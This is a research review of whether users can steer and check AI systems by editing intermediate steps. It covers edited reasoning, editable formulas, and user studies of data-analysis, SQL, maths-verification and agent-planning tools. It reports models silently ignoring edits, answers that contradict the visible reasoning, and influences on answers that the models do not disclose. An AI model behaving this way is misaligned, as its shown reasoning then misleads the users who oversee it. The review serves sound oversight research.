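Somov and colleagues tried two stronger sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model that someone might have altered the intermediate result and that the result should take priority over the original context. In the second, they called the result "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

The effects were inconsistent across models and tasks. With the strongest wording, F_Strong for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in chemistry grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking. For Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from 0.27 to 0.17 in grading and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 in fact-checking. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.30 regardless of the instructions.

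The paper's summary that stronger prompting brings limited gains is fair on average, but some gains were large. In fact-checking, the strongest wording raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. But Qwen3-235B's accuracy on that task fell from 0.40 to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would give about 0.5, so the model had probably stopped producing verdicts in a form the software could read.

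Instructions to prefer the edited text are less dependable than the tool, probably because they leave the original input visible to the model and don't make the rule any easier to apply. A designer who relies on them has to test them with the particular model and task, because the same instruction can improve one model's results and worsen another's.

Another option is to train the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer followed the edit, and the worse one kept the original conclusion. This raised F_Strong for Qwen3-8B from 0.52 to 0.73 in chemistry grading, from 0.19 to 0.26 in table checking and from 0.30 to 0.37 on program traces. Llama-3.1 8B improved from 0.22 to 0.34 on program traces, but its results varied so much between training runs that the gain is uncertain. Its other gains were 0.03 or less.

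The training also shows that other measures of quality can mislead. In fact-checking, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong slipped from 0.31 to 0.29. A user would find the trained model more accurate and more consistent, but would have no better chance of changing its verdict by editing the checklist.

All of these results come from open models, because the experiment requires researchers to write the beginning of the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. The researchers also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Today's strongest commercial models might follow edits better, or they might bypass them more because they can solve more tasks directly. The CRUXEval results provide some reason to expect the second. The method also needs tasks with a single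 correct answer. Many different friendly paragraphs about Alex's talk would be acceptable, so the method can't measure how often such a paragraph would reflect an edit to the list of problems.

### Does isolating the steps help?

An older experiment gives some evidence on isolation. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting one model, related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3, to reason about 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

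In the first method, the model wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the second, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single call. The third method, called factored decomposition, used a separate call for each subquestion, so the model answered it without seeing the original question. For example, to answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model said when The Shins formed in one call and when Paramore formed in another.

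The researchers then put a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and asked for the final answer again.

| Method | Accuracy without mistakes | Final answers that changed after a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% |

Most of the increase came from writing the reasoning as questions and answers. Putting each subquestion in its own call added only about five percentage points and lowered accuracy by nearly four points. Separate calls mattered more in another test, in which the user's message suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning and 29.1 with subquestions in one call, but only 9.2 with separate calls. The smaller drop makes sense because the suggestion can't directly affect a call that doesn't include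 it.

These percentages aren't comparable with F_Strong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted any change in the final answer, whether or not it was the one the mistake implied. Some mistakes also shouldn't have changed the answer. For example, if a step gives a wrong year for The Shins that is still before 2004, the answer about Paramore stays the same. The model could also correct the mistake when it rewrote the later steps.

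Even the third method wasn't fully isolated, because the last call received the original question along with the subanswers. The model could therefore answer which band came first from its training data, without using either date. Ruling this out would require giving the last call only the two dates and asking which is earlier, a comparison that ordinary code could make.

### Editing weights instead of text

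He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, take this idea further and replace the model's final decision with a formula that users can edit. For a decision such as whether to approve a loan, a language model first lists relevant factors, such as stable employment and a good credit history. The system then asks the model how likely approval would be for up to 256 combinations of these factors. It fits the following formula to the replies:

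P(approval) = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Here fⱼ is 1 if factor j is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight βⱼ is how much that factor matters, γᵢⱼ adds an effect when factors i and j occur together, and α is a starting value. The function σ converts the total into a probability. For a new applicant, the language model identifies which factors are present, and the formula calculates the probability from them.

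An expert can exclude credit history by setting its weight to zero and removing its combined effects with other factors. In the paper's example, this raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. The edit removes all of the factor's influence in the formula. When the researchers instead told language models in words to ignore a factor, its influence fell by only 6% to 43%, depending on the model and the prompting method.

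They also tested whether such edits fix mistakes. Experts removed irrelevant factors or added missing ones in 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, which corrected 38 of the decisions. Equivalent written feedback to a model that reasoned step by step corrected 12.

This is encouraging for edits to an external formula, but the comparison has weaknesses. IDEA had failed on every case, and each decision had only two options, so any edit that flipped the result counted as a correction. A comparison with arbitrary edits would have shown how many flips came from expertise. The researchers also don't report how many correct decisions the same edits would have reversed, which matters because a new weight applies to every later case that uses the formula.

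The other 62 decisions stayed wrong, even though the formula applied every edit exactly. One reason could be that the language model still determines which factors are present. In one case from the paper's error analysis, an executive dismissed a proposal without reviewing the data, but a small model recorded that the decision-maker had evaluated it thoroughly. Changing the weight of "thorough evaluation" would not correct that record.

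### Can users steer a model by editing its reasoning?

Users might also try to edit the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates three possible results with a problem in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The researchers edit the model's reasoning to say that the person buys 7 more, which makes 12. The model may ignore the edit without comment and answer 8, point out that the problem says 3 and answer 8, or accept the edit and answer 12.

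The worst outcome for a user is when the model ignores an edit without any notice, because the reasoning on the screen then no longer matches the answer. If the output flags a disagreement with the edit, the user can at least see it and decide which is right.

Han, Lee and Do (2026) found in *RFEval* that this kind of mismatch is common. They tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in areas including mathematics, programming, law and the review of scientific papers. They placed a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They then compared the result with the model's normal output, leaving out cases where the model had already agreed with the flawed argument.

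Their definition of faithfulness has two parts. First, the reasoning and the answer must be coherent both with and without the inserted argument, and a change of position counts as coherent if the model explains it. Second, the inserted argument must change the position taken in either the later reasoning or the answer. By this standard, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful.

The most common cause of failure was that the model's output became incoherent after the insertion, as when the final answer abandoned the preceding reasoning without saying so. Lack of influence was a secondary cause, so the result doesn't mean that the models ignored half the edits. A model also fails the second part of the formula if it openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, although most users would welcome this.

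The results varied by task, much as they did for Somov and colleagues: 24% of cases were faithful in programming, 28% in mathematics and 70% in legal questions. In a mathematics problem, the model can recalculate and reach the right answer regardless of the preceding text. A legal question may have a respectable argument on either side, so the model can more easily continue from the one provided.

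Training for correct answers may make this worse. In two model families, Han and colleagues compared versions trained only on example solutions with versions trained further, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. The share of faithful cases fell from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. The preference training on edited checklists, by contrast, directly rewarded models for following the edit.

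Editing an agent's reasoning can also fail to change its action. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers changed statements in the reasoning of two small models that were deciding whether to move a file. A measurement of the models' internal state shifted towards the edited statement, but the decision changed in only one case. The researchers made the edit after the model had written its plan, so the rest of the text may still have supported the original action. A user who corrects one sentence but leaves the plan alone could easily get the same result.

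Deleting a sentence may not remove the idea either. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that when researchers remove a step and let the model continue, the model may write the same thing again. Statements about what to do next were especially likely to reappear, though removing them completely had large effects. To know whether a deletion worked, users would have to read the new reasoning as well as the new answer.

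When models ignore edits, it probably isn't usually because they recognise them as tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models were only slightly good at detecting such changes, and no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. Asking a model whether an edit affected its answer may not help much. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open models and, as its title states, the text can influence an answer without the model reporting it.

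Users often can't edit the reasoning of closed models. Han and colleagues note that some providers check that the reasoning text is unaltered, for example with a digital signature. When the researchers put altered reasoning into an ordinary message instead, the models frequently treated it as something the user had said. An interface built on such a model can display an editable copy of its reasoning, but the model may treat the edited version as a suggestion from the user.

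## Do editable steps help people catch the system's errors?

Users can correct a step only if they notice that it is wrong. Visible steps helped people notice errors in database queries and in worked solutions to mathematics problems. In a study that compared editable steps with a chat assistant for data analysis, people felt more in control with the editable steps but didn't reliably catch more errors.

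Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) ran the data-analysis study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT and an add-on that ran its code. The replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and participants often lost track of what the model had assumed. They used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct such assumptions. The researchers therefore built two systems that list the model's assumptions and let users edit them before the model writes the code.

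### Three systems and a task with two hidden faults

In the first task, participants wanted the five highest-rated products by the skincare brand Nivea from a large table of products. Without human intervention, the model missed Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean the rating column well enough to extract the numbers accurately. The answer could still look correct, because a list of five Nivea products doesn't show which products are missing.

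In the chat baseline, the model lists its assumptions, writes Python code for the whole task and runs it. Users can't edit the assumptions or the code, so to fix the result they have to send another message, such as a request to include the sub-brands.

The stepwise system splits the task into smaller goals. For one goal, the model might propose keeping only the rows whose brand is exactly "Nivea". A user who notices that this is too narrow can change it to any brand name containing "Nivea", and the model then writes and runs code for that step alone. The user sees the filtered table before the model proposes the next step, which might deal with the ratings.

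The phasewise system covers the whole task in each of three phases. It first shows the relevant columns, here brand and rating, and the model's assumptions about each. Users can open a summary of a column's values, where they might notice the sub-brands or oddly formatted ratings. The system then shows an editable plan, followed by editable code.

All three systems ran GPT-4 Turbo and let users read the code and inspect the intermediate tables. Only the two editable systems had a side panel for asking about a line of code or running a separate query on the data. The study therefore compared sets of features, not editing alone, much like Wu and colleagues' comparison of a chain with a single prompt box.

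The 18 participants regularly analysed data in Python, and 14 used it daily. Each did two tasks with each system. The researchers had altered the tasks and their data so that every task had two faults. They tested each task ten times on each system, and the model failed every time. Participants knew their job was to find the model's mistakes. When they said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if a fault remained.

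### Better ratings, similar performance

Participants felt more in control with both editable systems than with chat (p = 0.001 for stepwise, 0.004 for phasewise). They also found it easier to intervene when the model was doing something wrong. They rated verification as easier too, but this result is less certain because both p-values were 0.016, right at the researchers' threshold. That threshold corrects for comparing three pairs of systems, but not for asking eight survey questions.

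Participants didn't rate the editable systems as significantly better for steering the model towards the solution they wanted, and they didn't feel significantly more successful. The performance results fit this more modest picture:

| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hints needed (36 attempts per system) | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time on completed tasks | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

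In 31 of the 108 attempts (29%), participants said they had succeeded when a fault remained. That is a high rate for experienced programmers who knew they had to look for mistakes. After a task or two, they had probably also noticed that the model's first answer was always wrong, which most people at work have no reason to assume.

The number of hints didn't differ significantly between the systems (p = 0.606), but with so few attempts, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between chat and stepwise runs from about 7 percentage points in favour of chat to 35 in favour of stepwise.

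The stepwise system's lead in hints is less impressive once unfinished tasks are counted. According to their methods section, Kazemitabaar and colleagues recorded hints only for tasks that participants eventually got right, so no task should count as both hinted and unfinished. If each hint also belongs to a different task, participants failed to reach a correct answer without a hint on 14 tasks with chat and 12 with each editable system. One participant accounted for three of the seven unfinished tasks, so even this small difference depends heavily on individuals.

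The completion figures are weak evidence by themselves, because the hints helped people finish. The times are also rough, because participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

The researchers describe the ratings of greater control as perceptions and write that "actual control should be measured in future work". The hints come closest to an objective measure, but they show only whether people overlooked a fault, not how often an edit had the effect the person intended.

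### What the steps helped people see

Participants liked checking only a few lines of code at a time. In the stepwise system, each piece of code had its own output, so they could compare what a step was supposed to do with the table it produced. One said this forced them to think of unusual cases along the way.

Being able to edit the assumptions may also have encouraged people to question them. The chat baseline listed assumptions too, but one participant admitted to going along with them there and being more critical when they were editable. It is unclear how common this was, but it suggests that making assumptions editable can improve checking even when people don't change them.

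Neither benefit helps much when an assumption is missing. If the steps don't mention sub-brands, the user has to think of them on their own or find them in the data. In a task about Korean dramas, for instance, the model failed to filter out dramas whose genre was "Unknown". One participant noticed this in the phasewise system's summary of the genre column and changed the assumption to deal with it. Participants also ran 82 side queries, about three quarters of them to understand the data and its limitations. Much of the checking therefore relied on looking at the data, which the list of steps at most prompted people to do.

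Participants still had to read the code, because it might not implement even a sensible assumption. One person asked about an unfamiliar function and learned that it replaced missing values with the word "Unknown". Sometimes the code calculated the final answer in a single step or overwrote its own tables, which left no intermediate results to inspect. One participant guessed that they would just "need to trust" it.

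One participant also felt less need to validate the final result because they had inspected each step along the way. But an error may not be visible in any single step. In the Nivea task, one step keeps the rows whose brand is "Nivea", another sorts them by rating, and a third returns the top five. Each step could match its description exactly, and the answer would still leave out the sub-brands. The user has to compare the result with the original question to catch this.

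Showing more information also had drawbacks. Participants found the phasewise system significantly more overwhelming than chat (p = 0.008), and one complained that some of the assumptions it listed were irrelevant to the task.

### Edits lost when an earlier step changes

Correcting one error could also undo an earlier correction. For example, a user of the stepwise system might fix the code that cleans the ratings, then notice that an earlier step left out the sub-brands. When they edit that step, the system regenerates everything after it, which erases their fix to the ratings code.

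This happens because the model writes each step from the content that comes before it. The user's repair was in a later step, so it isn't part of the input when the model rewrites that step. The software kept the old version in a separate tab, so the repair wasn't permanently lost, but the user had to repeat it in the new version.

One participant was surprised that the system "forgot about" their edit. Others learned to avoid changing early steps, even when a correction naturally belonged there. Another worried about having to reread everything after every small change. This worry seems justified, because regeneration can bring back an error the user has already fixed, in a step they now believe to be correct.

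The opposite problem occurs when users edit the code but not the assumption above it. The system didn't update earlier steps to match later ones, so the screen could show an assumption that the code no longer followed. One participant accepted this, reasoning that they had taken over from the AI by then. But the outdated assumption could easily mislead someone who audited the analysis later.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues also observed that the model sometimes appeared to ignore an edited assumption when it wrote the code. Somov and colleagues' experiments suggest that this problem would occur even without regeneration. So when an old error returns, a user can't easily tell whether the software discarded the edit or the model ignored it.

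One participant wanted the system to highlight the later steps that a change might invalidate, instead of regenerating them all. Users would then keep their repairs but have to work out which still made sense.

### Larger gains with database queries

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, avoided most of this problem by regenerating only the part the user had edited. Their system, STEPS, turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and explains the query in a series of short sentences. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a later system that uses the same method and also shows the data each step returns.

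In an example from the later paper, a user asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. One line of the explanation is "Keep the records where month is January." The user can see that this line covers only one month of the quarter and omits the year. She changes it to cover January to March and adds another line for the year, and the system updates the query.

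Fixed rules translate the query into these sentences, so the explanation should describe what the query does. A language model explaining the query freely might describe what the user asked for and leave out the mistake. For simple edits, such as a different column name, the software changes the query directly, without a model.

Both studies compared the editable explanations with two older tools. MISP presents multiple-choice questions about the query, and DIY lets users change parts of it from drop-down menus. Participants had ten minutes with each tool to work through eight tasks of varying difficulty.

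| Study | Tool | Queries completed, out of 8 | Completed queries that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues, 24 people | STEPS | 6.7 | 86% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 68% |
| | MISP | 3.0 | 57% |
| *SQLucid*, 30 people | SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 67% |
| | MISP | 3.0 | 56% |

The last column is more relevant to catching errors, because an incorrect completed query is one the user accepted. With STEPS, about one in seven of the queries participants completed was still wrong. Participants also reported the most confidence with STEPS, so confidence and accuracy rose together across the tools. This doesn't show whether they were less confident about the queries they got wrong.

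In the later study, the model's first query was right 48% of the time, and wrong ones took an average of 1.8 edits to fix. If no user broke a correct query, users repaired roughly two thirds of the wrong ones. The half of participants who had never used SQL still got an average of 5.4 of the eight tasks right, compared with 5.9 for the five experts.

The results for the older tools are almost identical in the two studies, and so is the average session length of 79 minutes. This may be a very close replication, but we don't know whether the studies share participants or data, so it's safer not to count them as two independent results.

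Tian and colleagues also tested STEPS with a simulated user who spotted every error and described the correction perfectly, and 97.9% of the queries came out right. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 86% for real people because the tasks and scoring differed, but it suggests that the editing mechanism worked very well and that many of the real users' remaining failures came from overlooking an error or describing the fix unclearly.

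The large advantage over the older tools partly reflects how limited those tools were. In the earlier study, 14 of the 24 participants found it hard to understand or check the queries with MISP or DIY, and DIY users could only make corrections listed in a menu. The editable explanations therefore made errors easier both to see and to fix, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. In the later study, experts also did much better with SQLucid than with DIY (5.9 correct tasks versus 3.8), so the gain can't have come only from translating SQL for people who couldn't read it.

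### Finding the faulty step in a mathematical solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied noticing errors separately from fixing them. Participants could move through a model's solution but not change it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 university students to one of four formats and gave each student ten solutions to school mathematics problems. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the wrong step.

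The baseline was ordinary text. The three interactive formats showed the same reasoning as highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, as lines of simple code, or as a graph connecting the quantities.

| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
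| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The correct judgements are weaker evidence than they appear, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore raise the score. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also gives little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones.

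Identifying the wrong step is a better test, because people can suspect a mistake without knowing where it is. People identified the wrong step 19 percentage points more often with the graph than with ordinary text, a substantial difference that was clearly significant in the direct comparison (p < 0.001). The overall tests are harder to rely on, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for the judgements, the wrong steps and the times, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. None of the differences in time between pairs of formats was significant.

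We also can't be sure that the interactive controls caused the improvement. All three interactive formats put the problem next to the solution, listed the problem's key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. A student could use the list to spot a wrong number without rereading the problem. Unlike the highlighted text, the program format didn't hide later steps, yet its users did about as well. This suggests that revealing one step at a time wasn't the main benefit.

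### Do people edit when nothing prompts them?

Participants in the database studies had a clear reason to edit, since they were trying to produce a correct query. *Interactive Reasoning* tested Hippo, an editable reasoning tree, on more open-ended tasks. Its 16 participants considered everyday ethical dilemmas, such as whether to override the wishes of parents with failing memory and take over their finances.

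Participants rated their control at 5.75 out of 7 with the tree and 4.19 with editable text (p = 0.003). They also felt more aware of the assumptions in the reasoning with the tree (6.25 against 4.69), but their satisfaction with the final response didn't differ significantly between the two versions. These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the study couldn't test whether people accepted fewer errors with the tree.

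People rarely changed the tree unless Hippo requested their input. Hippo pauses for a comment where the user's circumstances or preferences might matter, and every participant responded to these requests. With the plain text, only four people typed in anything of their own. One participant knew they could edit it but didn't know where to start.

This matters for catching errors because a system can prompt users for help only at points it has flagged as uncertain. The model that misses Nivea's sub-brands may well not flag the brand column. Questions from the system can therefore involve people while drawing their attention away from the error.

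Being more involved didn't always make people more careful, either. Seven participants felt more cautious about the final response after using the tree, seven felt less cautious and two were neutral. One participant trusted the response more because they had spent longer on the reasoning and expected the response to match their feedback. That trust would be misplaced if the model had ignored the feedback, and the researchers didn't systematically check whether it had. Hippo highlights the parts of the reasoning related to each sentence of the response, but it matches them by similarity of meaning, so a highlight doesn't show that an edit caused the sentence.

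### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had to give 13 hints in 36 attempts with chat, and 8 with the stepwise system. This difference is in the same direction as the database results, but it comes from far fewer answers. The 30 people who used *SQLucid* completed nearly 200 queries with it, so a difference of similar size would be much easier to detect in that study.

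The chat baseline was also harder to beat than MISP or DIY. Its users could ask for any change, and as experienced programmers they could read the code and inspect the tables, so they already had most of what they needed to find a fault. People who can't read SQL, and who can only answer set questions or choose from menus, have more to gain from an explanation they can edit freely.

Whether people catch an error probably depends mostly on what kind of error it is. "Month is January" is visibly wrong to anyone who asked about a quarter, and a student can see a wrong sum on the page. In the data-analysis tasks, the faults often came from something the steps didn't mention, such as a sub-brand or an extreme value in the data. Splitting work into smaller steps makes stated mistakes easier to spot but helps much less with omissions. The column summaries and side queries seem more promising for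 catching omissions, though nobody tested them separately in these studies.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from editing. The students in the mathematics study got better at finding errors without being able to edit anything, so a good display can be enough for that. None of the comparisons above gave one group editable steps and another group the same steps in read-only form. If both groups in such a study caught the same number of errors, editing would help only with repairs. If the group with editable steps caught more, as we would expect from the participant who became more critical of editable assumptions, then being able to make changes would itself be making people more attentive.

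## Does reviewing a plan lead people to trust it correctly?

In the largest experiment on this question, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, and letting them edit the plans didn't help. An agent wrote the plans, which were for everyday jobs such as paying a credit card bill. Such plans are harder to check than a database query or a sum because the actions haven't happened yet and the agent may not carry them out as written.

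### Six tasks and four versions of the agent

The experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 participants from Prolific, a website where people do research studies for pay. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved. It wrote a numbered plan with substeps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as setting an alarm.

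He and colleagues let about half the participants edit the plan, while the rest could only read it. In each group, about half could intervene while the agent carried out the plan, and the rest had to accept whatever it did. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people, and everyone did the same six tasks in random order.

Participants who could edit the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one main step into two. Deleting a step also deleted its substeps. They could also open a list of the actions available to the agent. Participants who could intervene saw each action before it ran. They could approve it, ask for a different one in their own words, or pick an action themselves and fill in the details. If they disliked the result, they could have the agent try that step again, but they couldn't go back and change the plan.

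Every group saw the plan, so the study compares reading a plan with reading and editing it. It can't show whether people are better off seeing a plan than not seeing one.

### People trusted almost every plan

Calibrated trust means trusting a plan when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. To measure it, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, yes or no. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, after any edits. A 5 meant that the plan covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. The score for one person on one task was:

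- 1 if the person answered yes and the plan's quality was 5, or answered no and its quality was below 5;
- 0 otherwise.

Three of the agent's six original plans were correct and three were flawed. Trusting all six without reading them would give an average score of 0.50, as would tossing a coin for each. The four groups scored between 0.50 and 0.51.

| Task | Quality of original plan | Average quality in the two editing groups | Calibrated trust in the plan, lowest to highest group |
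| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0.11–0.27 |
| 2. Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 |
| 3. Television repair | 3 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 0.03–0.10 |
| 4. Alarms | 5 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 0.80–0.97 |
| 5. Flights | 5 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 0.82–0.90 |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 0.75–0.85 |

In the two groups that couldn't edit, people trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the correct ones. We can work out these rates from the scores because the quality of each plan was fixed in those groups. The high scores on the last three tasks therefore don't show that people recognised good plans.

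The scoring does make people look somewhat worse than they were, because a plan's rating poorly predicted the outcome when the agent ran it. The credit card plan was rated only 3 because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet the agent reached a correct outcome 78% of the time when nobody intervened. (The paper's appendix says the missing number prevents the agent from completing the task, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.) The Japan plan was rated 5 but led to a correct outcome only 6% of the time. Participants had been asked about the outcome, so someone who predicted it well would often have lost points on both tasks.

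Trust in the currency exchange plan was still misplaced. In the group that could neither edit nor intervene, 89% trusted the plan, but it never produced a correct outcome.

### When editing repairs a plan and when it damages one

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The first main step of the agent's plan is to log in to the account, and the second is to conduct the transactions, with the purchase and the sale as substeps. Because the agent takes only one action per main step, it buys the euros but never sells the dollars.

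A user who spots this can press the "split" button at the sale to make it a separate main step, and the agent can then carry out both transactions. Editing raised the share of correct outcomes from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other, so most participants who could edit still didn't get the right outcome. Those who could only intervene later couldn't add the missing step, so they had no way to get the right outcome.

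In ordinary English, the plan is complete, since it lists both transactions in the right order. It is wrong only because it breaks a software rule that participants had just learned in a tutorial. The task therefore tests whether people can apply a new rule more than whether they can spot a bad plan. Still, a commercial plan editor could easily have similar rules, and its users may not get a tutorial.

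The alarm task shows that editing can do harm. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should be at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan correctly sets the weekday alarm, cancels Thursday's, and sets a new one for Thursday evening. Without editing, the outcome was correct 95% of the time in one group and 89% in the other. With editing, these rates fell to 75% and 82%.

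He and colleagues don't report which edits caused the damage, but a user might, for example, delete the step that cancels Thursday's alarm, thinking it redundant because the next step sets a new time. The agent would then leave both alarms on for Thursday. Across all tasks, participants used the delete button 394 times, more often than the add and split buttons combined. The plan's wording may also have led users to make changes, because the first step is titled "Set the alarm for every day", although the substep correctly lists Monday to Friday.

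When the researchers excluded plans that editing had made worse, the two editing groups' success on the alarm task rose to 94% and 88%, about the same as for people who couldn't edit. The edits were therefore probably the reason the editing groups had done worse.

Some decline was to be expected on the three tasks with correct plans, because those plans started at 5 and could not improve. The results for the credit card and television repair tasks are more worrying, because those plans had room for improvement and their average quality still fell slightly. The drop was statistically significant for the repair task. Across all six tasks, average quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it.

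Whether plan editing helps therefore depends on how often the original plans are wrong and whether users can spot the errors. If an agent's plans are nearly always right, most edits that change what it does will either reflect the user's preferences or be mistakes.

### Intervening helped when the agent strayed from a good plan

The trip to Japan went wrong for a reason that nobody could have found in the plan. The agent was supposed to draw up several itineraries and ask the user to choose one. When it ran by itself, it usually chose the first and booked hotels for it, although only the second matched the request.

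Participants who could intervene were able to correct the choice before the booking, and this was the only task on which intervening significantly increased the share of correct outcomes:

| Correct outcomes | Could do neither | Could intervene only | Could edit only | Could do both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
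| 3. Television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Even on this task, more than three quarters of the people who could intervene ended up with the wrong trip. To notice the error, they would have had to compare the chosen itinerary with a long request that included seven sights and a fixed date for one of them.

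On other tasks too, a good plan did not guarantee a correct result, so supervising an agent involves more than knowing when to trust its plan. Of 717 runs that started from a plan with the top rating, 235 ended in a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the agent either got the details of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action.

Seeing what the agent did made some people more suspicious. In the group that could only watch, 89% trusted the currency plan, but only 52% trusted the result, which was missing one of the two transactions. That is a considerable improvement, but about half still accepted an incomplete job. Calibrated trust in results averaged 0.64 to 0.66, and being able to intervene did not significantly change it.

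He et al. predicted that editing and intervening would each improve both calibrated trust and performance. The data supported none of these four hypotheses.

### More effort and less confidence

Being involved also added to participants' workload, which they rated on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Editing plans affected their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while intervening affected their ratings of effort and of their own performance. People who did both reported the highest workload.

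Participants who could edit were also less confident about the plans, and those who could intervene were less confident about the execution. Their lower confidence did not make them more discerning. The groups did not differ on a separate questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole.

Most participants used the tools, so neglect doesn't explain the lack of benefit. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene did so at least once. But many probably didn't examine the plans closely. One participant found the planning challenging and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

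People who reported more experience with automatic assistants tended to have worse-calibrated trust in the results, although the correlation was weak (−0.195).

### Would the result hold elsewhere?

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably get most of these plans and actions right. That would raise calibrated trust scores even if people became no better at judging plans, because someone who trusts everything scores 0.50 when half the plans are wrong and 0.95 when one in twenty is. A fairer comparison across models would report separately how often people trust correct plans and how often they trust flawed ones. People might also check plans less carefully if they were rarely wrong.

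The stakes were low. Participants earned about £8 an hour, plus a bonus of 5p for each high-quality plan and each correct result, or at most 60p across all six tasks. Their pay didn't depend on whether they answered the trust question correctly. Those who couldn't edit the plan had no financial reason to look for flaws, because they couldn't fix them. People would probably read more carefully if the agent were about to spend their own money, but it's uncertain how much more. Even the experienced programmers who checked data analyses in a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues often accepted faulty results.

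The researchers excluded four participants because more than three of their six plans were rated 1 or 2 for quality. Only one of the original plans was rated that low, so the rule could only exclude people in the editing groups. This made editing look slightly better than it was, though the effect is probably small with four people out of about 125. Some of the four may have been careless, but a real product would have careless users too.

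The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. That matters little for the main result, because average scores for calibrated trust in plans were practically identical.

The more serious limitation is that participants had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. One participant suggested a cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again, which is closer to how later systems work.

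### Later planning tools: more control, but no test of trust

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which researchers plan a literature search with an agent. Users can edit each step, assign it to the agent or to themselves, and correct its output, such as a list of papers. They can also change the plan after seeing a step's output, and the agent then reruns the later steps.

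In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface with the same agent to work on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa higher for steering the system towards something helpful (median 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat; p = 0.005). Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the output didn't differ significantly.

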